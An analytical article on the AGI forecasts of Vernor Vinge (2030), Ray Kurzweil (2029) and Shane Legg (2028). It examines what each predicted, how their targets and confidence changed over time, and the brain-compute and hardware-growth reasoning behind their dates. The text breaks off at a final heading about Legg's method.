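# Fixed AGI dates held for decades: Vinge's 2030, Kurzweil's 2029 and Legg's 2028

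## What exactly did Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg predict?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks a human can. People have been predicting when it will arrive for about as long as the field of AI has existed, and many of their dates have passed. Three forecasts have a better reputation. Vernor Vinge in 1993, Ray Kurzweil in 1999 and Shane Legg in 2009 each predicted when human-level or superhuman intelligence would arrive. Readers remember the forecasts as 2030, 2029 and 2028, and each man became known for keeping his date. Those years are now close. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company says AGI is close too, and has set up an institute to study what comes next.

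Vinge, who died in 2024, taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. Kurzweil is an American inventor whose work includes early speech recognition software and a machine that reads print aloud. By 2024 he was a Principal Researcher and "AI Visionary" at Google, according to the jacket of his book *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). Legg was a researcher at the Gatsby Unit, a centre for theoretical neuroscience at University College London, when he published his forecast. A year later he co-founded DeepMind, which Google later bought.

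Summarizing each forecast as a name and a year is convenient, but it leaves out what the forecaster expected to happen and how sure he was.

### Vinge's window

Vinge presented his forecast in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. The abstract of Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*, begins: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." He added that the human era would end shortly after that. In the body of the essay he went further and wrote that he believed greater-than-human intelligence would actually be created within the next thirty years, that is, by 2023.

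The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years. Vinge did not want a deadline that kept moving later, so he named specific years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The year 2030 is the end of that 25-year range, not the date he predicted for the event.

Vinge's best guess, if he had one, was probably well before 2030. The middle of his window falls in 2017 or 2018. Later in the essay he remarked that he would be more comfortable viewing these events from a distance of a thousand years "instead of twenty", which suggests about 2013. He made that remark in passing, so it is weak evidence, but nothing in the essay singles out 2030 as the most likely year.

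Vinge attached no probability to the window, so it is hard to tell how surprised he would have been by an arrival outside it. His wording fits a one-in-ten chance of that as well as a one-in-four chance. He also allowed that the event might never happen. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued against the possibility of thinking machines, and Vinge called their arguments widely respected. He also mentioned a conjecture that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If any of these objections were right, he expected hardware improvements to start levelling off in the early 2000s, with no machine ever "waking up".

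The target itself was broader than AI. Vinge listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, wake up as a superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

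Only the first of these is an AI project in the ordinary sense. Vinge thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building a mind from scratch. A brain interface that made its users superhuman would have fulfilled his forecast without any AGI. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), a lightly edited version of the essay, gives the same four routes and the same range of dates.

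In another respect, Vinge's bar was higher than AGI. He meant an intelligence that would take over driving progress, including by creating still more intelligent successors. A machine that only equalled a person would not have met that bar, although he had little doubt that more intelligent ones would soon follow. High test scores would not have been enough either, because Vinge thought that in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He took the idea of this runaway process from the British statistician I. J. Good, who described in the 1960s how an "ultraintelligent machine" would design better machines than itself.

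Vinge called the result of the runaway the *singularity*, a point at which existing ways of understanding the world stop working and "a new reality rules". He expected it to be abrupt, with people living in a "Post-Human era" a month or two afterwards, or perhaps a day or two.

### Kurzweil's snapshot of 2029

Kurzweil's date, by contrast, began as one of four years he chose to describe in the last part of Kurzweil (1999), *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which has a chapter each on the world in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He wrote these chapters in the present tense, as if reporting from that year, and ended each with an imaginary conversation with a woman living then. He did not name the year in which machines match people, but they have not done so in the 2019 chapter and more or less have in the 2029 chapter, so it falls somewhere in between.

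In Kurzweil's 2019, computers have the processing capacity of a human brain but not quite its intelligence. He puts that capacity at 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second, available in a device costing $4,000 in 1999 money. (The book's table of contents gives the price as $1,000.) The advantages of human intelligence have become harder to identify. People frequently report that computers have passed the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Knowledgeable observers reject these reports because the judges were too unsophisticated or the interviews too short. The woman in the dialogue has just served as a judge and took about twenty minutes to spot the computer.

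Kurzweil predicted that by 2029, $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a thousand human brains. Computers would appear to pass versions of the Turing test that both human and machine authorities considered valid, and it would be "difficult to cite human capabilities of which machines are incapable." Machines would create significant new knowledge with little or no human help, and many of the leading artists would be machines. Almost nobody would work in farming, manufacturing or transport, and most people would believe the machines that claimed to be conscious.

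Kurzweil's forecast covers much more than "human-level AI by 2029", which is how people usually repeat it. But he was more guarded than that slogan about whether machines would match humans. In his 2029, people still disagree about whether computers really pass the test, and about whether machine intelligence equals human intelligence "in all of its diversity". Researchers have also decoded fewer than half of the brain's specialised regions.

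Kurzweil's prediction was simplified from the start. According to the jacket text of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, computers would exceed the brain's memory and computing power by 2020, "with human attributes not far behind". Someone who read only the jacket could reasonably have inferred a date in the early 2020s. In the prologue, however, Kurzweil warned that brain-sized hardware would not automatically bring the flexibility of human intelligence, and gave machines "the next several decades" to surpass any particular human skill. In a March 1999 interview for The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, he tied 2029 to the ability to scan a person's brain, record every detail that matters to its processing, and re-create those processes in a computer. That is hard to square with the book's chapter on 2029, in which most of the brain's regions are still undeciphered. The jacket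 of his 2024 book gives the familiar version, that he first predicted in his 1999 and 2005 books that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. This is a fair summary of the 1999 chapter, provided one remembers that he also expected controversy over it.

Kurzweil gave no probabilities or range of years. The closest he came to stating a level of confidence was in the imaginary conversations, where he calls his predictions "fairly conservative" and later jokes that he won't have to worry about being embarrassed for at least a few decades.

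Kurzweil's 2029 date is for human-level machines. He predicts the singularity for 2045, a date he traces to his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. By the singularity he means the merging of people with AI, when he expects a layer of artificial neurons in the cloud to extend the human brain and multiply its computing power millions of times. He puts about sixteen years between human-level machines and the singularity, whereas Vinge expects the singularity to follow almost immediately after the first superhuman mind. Ordinary life continues in Kurzweil's depiction of 2029, with a census to prepare, a patent lawsuit to fight, and a son at Stanford who attends from home.

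### Legg's curve

Legg was the only one of the three to state his forecast in probabilities. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, the December 2009 edition of his annual blog review of his predictions, he said he had been predicting "roughly human level AGI in the year 2025" for ten years. To be more precise, he now gave a probability distribution that peaked at about 2025 and had an expected value of 2028. He explained that the probability he gave to the years between 2030 and 2040 had raised the average, and that he had not become more pessimistic. His 90% region ran from 2018 to 2036.

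There are three common ways to reduce such a curve to a single date. The *mode* is the most likely year, where the curve peaks. The *median* is the year that AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after. The *mean*, or expected value, is the average of all the years, each weighted by its probability. The three are the same on a symmetrical curve with one peak. Legg's curve was lopsided, because AGI could not arrive before the date of his post but could easily arrive decades after it, and a long tail of late years affects the mean most. If he had moved two percentage points of probability from 2030 to 2100, the mean would have risen by 1.4 years (0.02 × 70), but the mode and the median would not have changed.

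Legg did not give a median in 2009. On a curve of this shape, the median usually lies between the mode and the mean, which would make it 2026 or 2027. Fortune (2025) writes that Legg has for decades called 2028 his "median forecast". In the 2009 post, however, 2028 is the mean and a new figure, and the date he had held for ten years is 2025. The dates are only a few years apart, but a median of 2028 would mean a 50% chance of AGI by then. A mode of 2025 means only that no other single year is more likely, and the chance of AGI in that year may still be quite small.

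The mean date is finite only if the event is certain to happen eventually, because even a small probability of "never" makes the average wait infinite. By quoting an expected value, Legg was in effect either ruling out "never" or setting it aside, whereas Vinge had kept it open. A median stays finite as long as the probability of "never" is below one half.

A forecaster is well *calibrated* if events happen about as often as the forecaster's stated probabilities imply. When such a forecaster gives many 90% regions, on many questions, about nine in ten will contain the true answer. Legg's single region cannot show whether he was well calibrated, but it implies that he expected to be wrong about one time in ten. In the comments under the post, Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on the future of AI, immediately questioned that confidence. He objected that people of similar ability and knowledge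 did not cluster around the same years, so 90% confidence in an 18-year span needed an explanation of why they disagreed. Legg answered that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, AGI design and the growth of computing power all at once, and that the few he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that this was quite likely a biased sample. Shulman then named a counterexample, the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, who disagreed very strongly. Legg hoped Tenenbaum was right, but doubted that cognitive science had much to contribute to AGI.

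Legg was less exact about the target than about the date. "Roughly human level" could mean the level of a typical person or that of the most gifted, and he did not say which in the post. He made that distinction much later. *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, in The Decoder, reports that he uses *minimal AGI* for a system that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and *full AGI* for one that can also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. His 2009 wording seems closer to minimal AGI, though that reading relies on hindsight. Legg also predicted that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny that it had.

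### Three dates, three events

If an AI in 2028 could do the ordinary mental work of an ordinary person, it would probably fulfil Legg's forecast. It would only partly fulfil Kurzweil's forecast for 2029, in which machines have nearly every human ability and produce new knowledge on their own. Vinge's forecast would still be open, because nothing would yet have exceeded human intelligence. A superhuman mind produced through brain implants or genetics would fulfil Vinge's forecast but not the other two. Kurzweil and Legg both expected people to keep disputing the achievement after it had happened, while the upheaval Vinge described would be difficult to miss.

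The predicted dates, like the predicted events, differ in kind. Legg's 2028 is the mean of a probability distribution, Kurzweil's 2029 is the year in which he set a description of the future, and Vinge's 2030 is the latest year in a range. Their central guesses, as far as the texts allow a comparison, are less tightly clustered, with Vinge's somewhere in the 2010s, Kurzweil's at some point in the 2020s, and Legg's between 2025 and 2028.

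| Forecaster | Year stated | Target | Date | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, by any of four routes | Within thirty years, so by 2023 | Surprise if before 2005 or after 2030; possibly never; no probabilities |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Machines that appear to pass valid Turing tests and lack hardly any human capability | By 2029 | No range or probabilities; continuing controversy over whether machines equal humans |
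| Legg | 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | Mode about 2025, mean 2028 | 90% region from 2018 to 2036 |

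## Did they really never change their dates?

A forecast can change while its year stays the same. The forecaster may become more or less confident, widen the range of years around the central one, or apply the old year to an easier achievement. Someone who checked only whether Vinge still said 2030, Kurzweil 2029 and Legg 2028 would miss these changes. They are easiest to spot in Legg's forecast, because he usually gave numbers when he restated it.

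### Vinge kept the range but loosened the event

In 2003, Vinge added comments to his essay. Beside his statement that he would be surprised if a superhuman mind arrived before 2005 or after 2030, he wrote that he still found the range reasonable. It was easy to reaffirm then, because the range would not begin for another two years and 2030 was 27 years away.

Vinge changed his description of the event more than its date. In 1993 he expected the "Post-Human era" to begin within a month or two of the first superhuman intelligence, or even within days. In the 2003 comments he distinguished a *hard takeoff*, in which superhuman minds gain control within a few hundred hours, from a *soft takeoff*, which lasts decades and perhaps more than a century. In a talk, Vinge (2005) shortened the hard takeoff to less than 100 hours and the soft takeoff to years. He added that people might disagree about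 when a soft takeoff began and ended. He still thought a hard takeoff was plausible and perhaps likely.

Vinge's dates became harder to check once he allowed for a soft takeoff. He had dated the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, not the upheaval after it, so there could still be a definite year. But some of his routes to that intelligence, such as ever closer links between people and computers, are gradual, and someone has to decide when the users count as superhuman. In his 1993 account, the consequences would have made the answer clear within weeks, but after a soft takeoff people could argue about it for years.

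It is less clear whether he became less confident. In 2005 he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", but the most likely non-catastrophic scenario on the horizon. The most likely of several scenarios can have a probability well below one half, so this sounds weaker than his 1993 statement that he believed superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. But he also allowed in 1993 that it might never arrive. He named no year in the 2005 talk, and only supposed that computing would keep improving exponentially for "another few decades", which would take it to about 2030 or somewhat later.

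Vinge's main doubt was about software. In the annotated essay he said the strongest argument against the singularity was that people might never learn to organise powerful hardware into a superhuman mind. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the best possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. If hardware doubled in power every two years, software would then improve by only a fixed amount every two years, with no runaway. In 2005 he listed symptoms of such a failure, including the collapse of large software projects and hardware demand too weak to keep up with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He gave no year by which their presence or absence should change anyone's mind.

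One of Vinge's dates passed in his lifetime. In March 1993 he believed that superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, but it did not exist by March 2023. His remaining date, 2030, is the more cautious one from the same passage, and he died six years before then.

### Kurzweil kept the year

Kurzweil's 2029 date, published in 1999, was itself a revision. Readers of his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), report that it predicted a computer would pass the Turing test between 2020 and 2070. The new date was consistent with that range, but it dropped the last forty years and was much earlier than the midpoint, 2045. People who describe his forecast as unchanged usually start counting after this revision.

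Kurzweil did not change his date after 1999. He repeated it in his 2005 book and again in 2024, after the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of optimistic AI forecasts, misunderstood Kurzweil's interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Marcus thought Kurzweil had moved AGI back, perhaps to 2032. Kurzweil emailed him on 22 June 2024 to say that he had "not revised and not redefined" his prediction, and Marcus (2024) published the email. Kurzweil still expected that by 2029 an AI would be able to perform any cognitive task an educated human can. His remark to Levy had been about matching the best human poets, which he considered a higher bar than AGI and one that might take longer to reach.

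Kurzweil's denial is convincing about the year but less so about the target. His 1999 chapter on 2029 described a world in which it was difficult to name a human capability that machines lacked, and many of the leading artists were machines. If no machine in 2029 can write as well as the best poets, such a capability will be easy to name. The 2024 definition is therefore easier to satisfy than the world he described in 1999. But he never made great poetry a condition of passing the Turing test, and few humans would meet that condition, so it seems fair to say that he kept his test and dropped some of the predictions that accompanied it.

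The newer definition can also be read in two ways. "An educated human" could mean one educated person, who knows a profession and is a layman in everything else. It could also mean any educated person working in their own field, a far more demanding standard that would require the machine to be a competent lawyer, engineer and physician at once. Either way, Kurzweil's standard is higher than Legg's, which refers to what people can typically do.

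Kurzweil's confidence is the only element that nobody can track over time. He gave no probability in 1999, and in the 2024 email he wrote only that he still believed AGI would arrive by 2029. His confidence might have risen from 60% to 95% between the two, or fallen from 95% to 60%, and his statements would be the same.

### Legg kept the number but changed its meaning

The evidence for Legg's early predictions is mostly his own recollection. In December 2009 he wrote that he had been predicting 2025 for ten years, and a year later he dated the prediction to 1999. In 2023 he remembered forming the view around 2001. The difference matters little, and an interview from about 2008 or 2009 supports his general claim. In *Interview with Shane Legg*, he told Despres that AI would boom around 2020 and that human-level AI "will be passed in the mid 2020's", though many people would not accept it.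 He expected things to get "really crazy" between 2025 and 2040. He gave no probabilities for these predictions.

The distribution in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* replaced that flat statement in December 2009. A few weeks later, in *The Teenies*, Legg (2010) predicted that more groups would start AGI projects in the coming decade, especially from 2015, and that some would build small AGIs able to learn interesting things but "nowhere near human level intelligence". This fits the distribution, which puts very little probability before 2020.

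In 2011 Legg restated his forecast twice, and the two versions do not match. In reply to an emailed questionnaire, he gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. Then on 31 December he wrote on his blog that he was again leaving his prediction unchanged, as a *log-normal* distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the waiting time has a long tail of late dates.

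Those two figures determine the whole curve once its starting date is known. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the wait, the mode is e^(μ − σ²), the median is e^μ and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2). Legg's mode was 13 years from the end of 2011, and his mean was 16. Dividing the mean by the mode gives 16/13 = e^(1.5σ²), so σ is about 0.37 and the median wait is about 15 years. The curve therefore reaches 10% in about 2021, 50% around the start of 2027 and 90% in about 2036. In his answers to the questionnaire, Legg put the 10% point three years earlier and the 90% point fourteen years later.

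So within one year Legg gave 2028 as both his mean and his median, and described both a fairly narrow curve and a very wide one. Perhaps he answered the questionnaire by feel and copied the blog figures from the year before. The largest practical difference is in the late tail. If there were no AGI by 2040, that would be strong evidence that he had been wrong on the blog's curve, but only a moderate surprise on the questionnaire's figures.

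Both statements also came with a condition that the 2009 post lacked. The questionnaire asked him to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress, and on his blog he assumed that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". The condition is reasonable, but it means that his overall probability of AGI by 2028 must have been somewhat lower than the figures he gave, unless he thought the risk of such a catastrophe was negligible.

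| When | Legg's figures | Target |
|---|---|---|
| About 2008–2009 | Mid-2020s, no probability | Human-level AI "passed" |
| December 2009 | Mode about 2025, mean 2028; 90% region 2018–2036 | Roughly human-level AGI |
| 2011, questionnaire | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | Human-level machine intelligence |
| 31 December 2011 | Log-normal, mode 2025, mean 2028 | Human-level AGI |
| October 2023 | 50% by 2028 | A machine that can do what people typically can |
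| December 2025 | 50% by 2028; full AGI three to six years later | Minimal AGI |
| November 2026 | About 65% before 2028 | AGI |

The median is the version of Legg's forecast that lasted. In the October 2023 podcast episode *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, host Dwarkesh Patel read Legg's 2011 blog statement back to him and asked how he had made such an accurate estimate. Legg replied that he thought there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He stressed that it was only 50%, and said he would not be surprised if AGI had not arrived by then, since research often runs into unexpected problems. He predicted that someone would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong. But the episode's title includes "2028 AGI" without a probability, and his forecast has circulated in roughly that form ever since.

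Legg's target became more definite over the same years. In his 2008 thesis, he tried to define intelligence mathematically for any agent. The measure adds up how well an agent does in every environment that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to environments that a short program can describe. But the length of the shortest program depends on the machine that runs it, so two people who choose different reference machines can rank the same agents differently. Legg told Patel that no choice is universally correct, and that the measure cannot be computed anyway. He came to think that human intelligence in a human environment was the most natural reference point. By 2023 he was defining AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do, and possibly more.

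He later called this *minimal AGI*. In a December 2025 Google DeepMind podcast episode, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, he explained to the mathematician Hannah Fry why he set the bar there. An AI below it would still fail at things we expect of people, while a much higher bar would exclude many people we consider generally intelligent. An AI reaches minimal AGI when it no longer fails at cognitive tasks in ways that would surprise us in a person.

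Legg proposed a two-stage test for minimal AGI. The AI first takes a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, on which researchers know how people typically perform, and a single failure disqualifies it. If it passes, a team spends a month or two looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI cannot, and may look inside the system to find one. If the team finds nothing, Legg would accept that the AI has reached minimal AGI for most practical purposes. He judged that the systems of December 2025 had not. They were poor at learning new skills over a long period, as a person does in a new job. They also had trouble with visual reasoning, such as working out that a car that looks smaller in a picture may be larger but further away.

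Legg's 2023 interview with Patel is good evidence that he did not introduce the word "minimal" in 2025 to keep his old date with an easier target. The definition he gave then is almost the same as the later one, and he had already described both the broad set of tests and the deliberate search for failures. In 2025 he mainly added the name and a separate timetable for full AGI, which includes exceptional human achievements. It is harder to rule out that his forecasts before 2023 had a more demanding target. "Roughly human level" could have meant either standard, and the older claim that AI would *pass* human level in the mid-2020s suggests something stronger than matching a typical person. Legg now expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which would mean between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrived in 2028. A reader who had taken his original forecast to cover the whole range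 of human ability would have to count that as a delay.

When Fry asked Legg whether he was still at 50-50 by 2028, Legg said yes and added that people could see this on his blog from 2009. The blog gives 2028 only as a mean. The figure of 50% by 2028 dates from the 2011 questionnaire.

On 25 November 2026, Legg openly revised his forecast towards an earlier arrival. He raised his probability of AGI arriving before 2028 to about 65%, after fifteen years at 50%.

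The size of Legg's revision depends on whether "by 2028" includes 2028 itself, since "before 2028" ends on 31 December 2027. In 2023 he evidently meant to include the whole year, because he imagined critics waiting until 2029 to declare him wrong. On that reading, he raised his probability and also moved the deadline a year earlier. His usage in December 2025 is less clear. He told Fry that minimal AGI might be one year away or five, and guessed "probably about two or so", which points to the end of 2027. If he meant that deadline for his 50%, he raised the probability without changing the date.

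### Which of the three dates was fixed?

Kurzweil's 2029 is the strongest case of an unchanged date. From 1999 to 2024 he predicted that machines would match people by 2029, and when Marcus thought he had moved the date, Kurzweil said in writing that he had not. But his description of what machines would be able to do in 2029 became more modest.

Legg's median stayed at 2028 from 2011 until 2025, but 2028 was not his first date. Before 2009, he had predicted 2025 without qualification for about ten years, and only later turned the forecast into a distribution. The original prediction failed, since he said in December 2025 that minimal AGI had not been reached. People would probably remember him for that failure if he had never worked out the distribution's mean. The distribution also peaks in 2025, but it is still consistent with that outcome because most of its probability lies in other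 years.

Vinge's 2030 is fixed in a weaker sense. It was the last year of a range, which he endorsed again ten years later, before the range had begun.

The comparison is a little unfair to Legg, who looks the least steady of the three largely because he published the most numbers. If Kurzweil had given the years by which he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AGI whenever someone asked him about 2029, those years might well have changed too.

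## How did each man arrive at his date?

All three men reasoned from the growth of computing power. The usual form of that reasoning is the *brain-compute argument*, the inference that human-level AI will come around the time computers match the brain's estimated processing power. Forecasters estimate how many operations the brain performs per second, then extend the past growth of computing to find the year when a machine of some chosen price can perform as many. They then add time for researchers to develop the software.

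### How many operations does a brain perform?

Nobody can measure the brain's operations per second directly, so forecasters have to build up an estimate from parts. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand it unusually well, and robot vision programs do a similar job.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each signalling an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina,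 so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the chess work of a 3 million MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his estimate for a whole brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check adds little support, because nobody had measured that fraction, and a third or a three-hundredth would have been about as plausible.

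In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) counted connections instead, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second in each connection. The result, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, is the same capacity he gave in his 1999 book and 200 times Moravec's figure.

The two men were estimating different things. Moravec's total works out at 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he said was probably too few to simulate a neuron. He was estimating the computation an efficient program would need to do the same job as a group of about a thousand neurons. Kurzweil allowed 200,000 calculations per second for each neuron, as if every connection were always busy and all of its activity mattered. He called his estimate "conservatively high", and mentioned a speculation by Moravec and others that efficient simulations need about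 1,000 times less computation than the neurons could theoretically perform. Dividing Kurzweil's total by 1,000 gives 2 × 10¹³ calculations per second, a fifth of Moravec's total.

### From operations to a year

According to Moravec, the computing power available to a single AI program had doubled every year since 1990 and had reached 500 MIPS by 1998. Getting from there to his 10¹⁴ takes about 17.6 doublings, and getting to Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ takes about 25.3. The crossing year then depends on how long a doubling takes. Moravec reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Starting from 500 MIPS in 1998, those rates lead to these years:

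| Time per doubling | Moravec's brain (10¹⁴) | Kurzweil's brain (2 × 10¹⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2016 | 2023 |
| 18 months | 2024 | 2036 |
| 24 months | 2033 | 2049 |

Moravec's own forecast, that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s, is closest to the middle row.

A large error in the estimate of the brain's computing speed causes a fairly small error in the date. If the true figure is ten times the estimate, computers need another ln(10)/ln(2) ≈ 3.3 doublings to reach it. That takes 3.3 years if speed doubles yearly, and 6.6 years if it doubles every two years. Even the 200-fold gap between Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates is only 7.6 doublings, or about 8 to 15 years, which is why quite different estimates give dates within a decade or two of each other.

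Kurzweil used this arithmetic to answer the critic Edward Rothstein, who suggested in a discussion printed as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil replied that a thousandfold error would delay his forecast by 9 years, a millionfold error by 17, and a billionfold error by 26. With one doubling a year, the delays would be about 10, 20 and 30 years. His are shorter because he expected the doublings to speed up.

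By this arithmetic, two people whose estimates of the brain's computing power differ 200-fold can still publish dates only eight years apart, so close dates are no sign that either understands the brain. The forecast is much more sensitive to the growth rate. In the table, lengthening the doubling time from one year to two delays the crossing by 17 years on Moravec's estimate and by 26 on Kurzweil's.

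The predicted date also depends on the price of the machine. Moravec thought that the successors of the largest supercomputers of 1998 would have more than enough power for a human mind within a decade. But he did not expect anyone to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available, so he based his date on when computers costing about $1,000 would have that power. That price is 20,000 times lower, a difference of about 14 doublings. Choosing it adds 14 to 29 years, more than his disagreement with Kurzweil about the brain does.

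Moravec's own forecasts show how much the date depends on the assumed price of the machine. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that he first put the brain at 10¹² operations per second, and wrote in 1974 that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a machine in about ten years. By the mid-1980s he had estimated the retina's computation and scaled it up by the number of neurons, which gave 10¹³. He then expected a $10,000 computer to reach that by about 2020 or 2030. For his 1998 book he scaled by volume instead, got 10¹⁴, and expected a $1,000 machine to reach it by about 2030. His date had moved from the mid-1980s to about 2030. The hundredfold increase in his estimate of the brain accounts for roughly 7 to 13 years of that delay, and most of the rest came from assuming an inexpensive computer instead of a huge, expensive project.

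### Vinge and the hardware curve

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he based his thirty-year forecast "largely" on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He cited Moravec for the trend but did not publish a calculation.

In his essay, Vinge comes closest to deriving his date when he describes a workshop that Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer company, held in August 1992. Some participants thought that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's raw power. Most agreed with Moravec's estimate that computers would match it in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's own range of 2005 to 2030 fits just inside that. He did not say that he took it from there, but the similarity suggests that he was estimating when the hardware would be ready and allowing little extra time for the software.

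That is odd, because he thought developing the software would be "a tricky process" with many false starts, and that self-aware machines would probably not appear until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. If computers had matched the brain only towards the end of the workshop's forty years, his range would have been too early by his own reasoning.

His other routes to superhuman intelligence may explain why this did not trouble him. Better interfaces and networks build on human minds, so they do not require a machine equal to a brain. He counted the variety of routes as a further reason for confidence. But it is hard to see how a hardware curve can date a route that does not need brain-level hardware. He could expect hardware progress to help those routes without knowing how much progress they would need.

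Vinge also worried more than Kurzweil that the brain's computing power had been grossly underestimated. A few participants suspected that computers were ten billion times less powerful than the brain. Closing that gap would take 33 doublings, or 33 to 66 years if computing power kept doubling every one to two years. Kurzweil would have treated that as a delay, but Vinge thought hardware progress might level off first, because engineers need ever better automation to design ever more complex chips.

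### Kurzweil: accelerating returns and a copied brain

Kurzweil expected the computing speed that a dollar buys to keep growing exponentially. He plotted the speed that $1,000 would buy with each of 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century, and found that it had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. The improvement had continued through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Each technology followed an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it neared its limits, and then a new one replaced it. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to succeed them.

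He explained the pattern by what he calls the *law of accelerating returns*: people use each generation of a technology to build the next, so progress feeds on itself. Kurzweil also gave it a simple mathematical form. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to power:

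V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then added that the world's spending on computing, N, also grows exponentially, so that dW/dt = c₂NV. The growth rate now rises exponentially too, which produces *double exponential* growth. (His printed solution has t² in the exponent, so it grows more slowly than his equations imply, but the curve he fitted to the historical data is a true double exponential.) On that curve, $1,000 buys 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023. Elsewhere in the same essay he gives the date as about 2020.

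The exponential growth depends on c₂ staying constant, which means a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much engineers already know. If improvements instead get harder to find, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the square root of computing power, then W grows as t² rather than exponentially, even with steady spending. The equations therefore don't establish that the trend will continue, because they rest on the assumption that returns do not diminish, and the evidence for that assumption is the historical curve itself.

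Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a human brain by about 2023. This date assumed that from 2000 onwards computers would mostly perform the kind of calculation found in neural networks, at no more than a hundredth of the cost of conventional calculations. He estimated that this saving was worth about six years of progress in 2001 and somewhat less later on. Without it, the date would slip to the late 2020s, leaving almost no time to develop the software before 2029.

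Kurzweil called hardware necessary but not sufficient. He proposed to get the software by *reverse-engineering* the brain, which means studying its structure closely enough to copy how it works. He argued that this was easier than it sounds, because the genome specifies the brain's initial design in only about 100 million bytes once the repetition is removed. Most of the brain's complexity comes later, from experience. He pointed to the researcher Lloyd Watts, who had turned findings about the brain's auditory regions into software that located and identified sounds in real time.

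In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain's processing power by around 2020 and that people would have largely mastered the software of intelligence by 2029. He had a century of data for the hardware date but nothing comparable for the nine years between it and 2029. Brain scanning was improving, and he expected detailed maps of the brain in the 2020s. But the scanning method he considered most practical, sending billions of blood-cell-sized robots through the brain's capillaries, would not be ready until around 2030, slightly after his date for the software.

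Kurzweil knew that software was the weaker half of his argument. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he remarked that many observers accepted his hardware forecast but that the software was more controversial. He gave a simpler account in a March 2025 talk, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), saying he had used the price-performance data in 1999 to predict human-level intelligence by 2029. He could get 2020 or 2023 from the data, but he had to add the remaining years based on his judgement of how fast neuroscience and software would advance.

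### Legg: from computing power to algorithms

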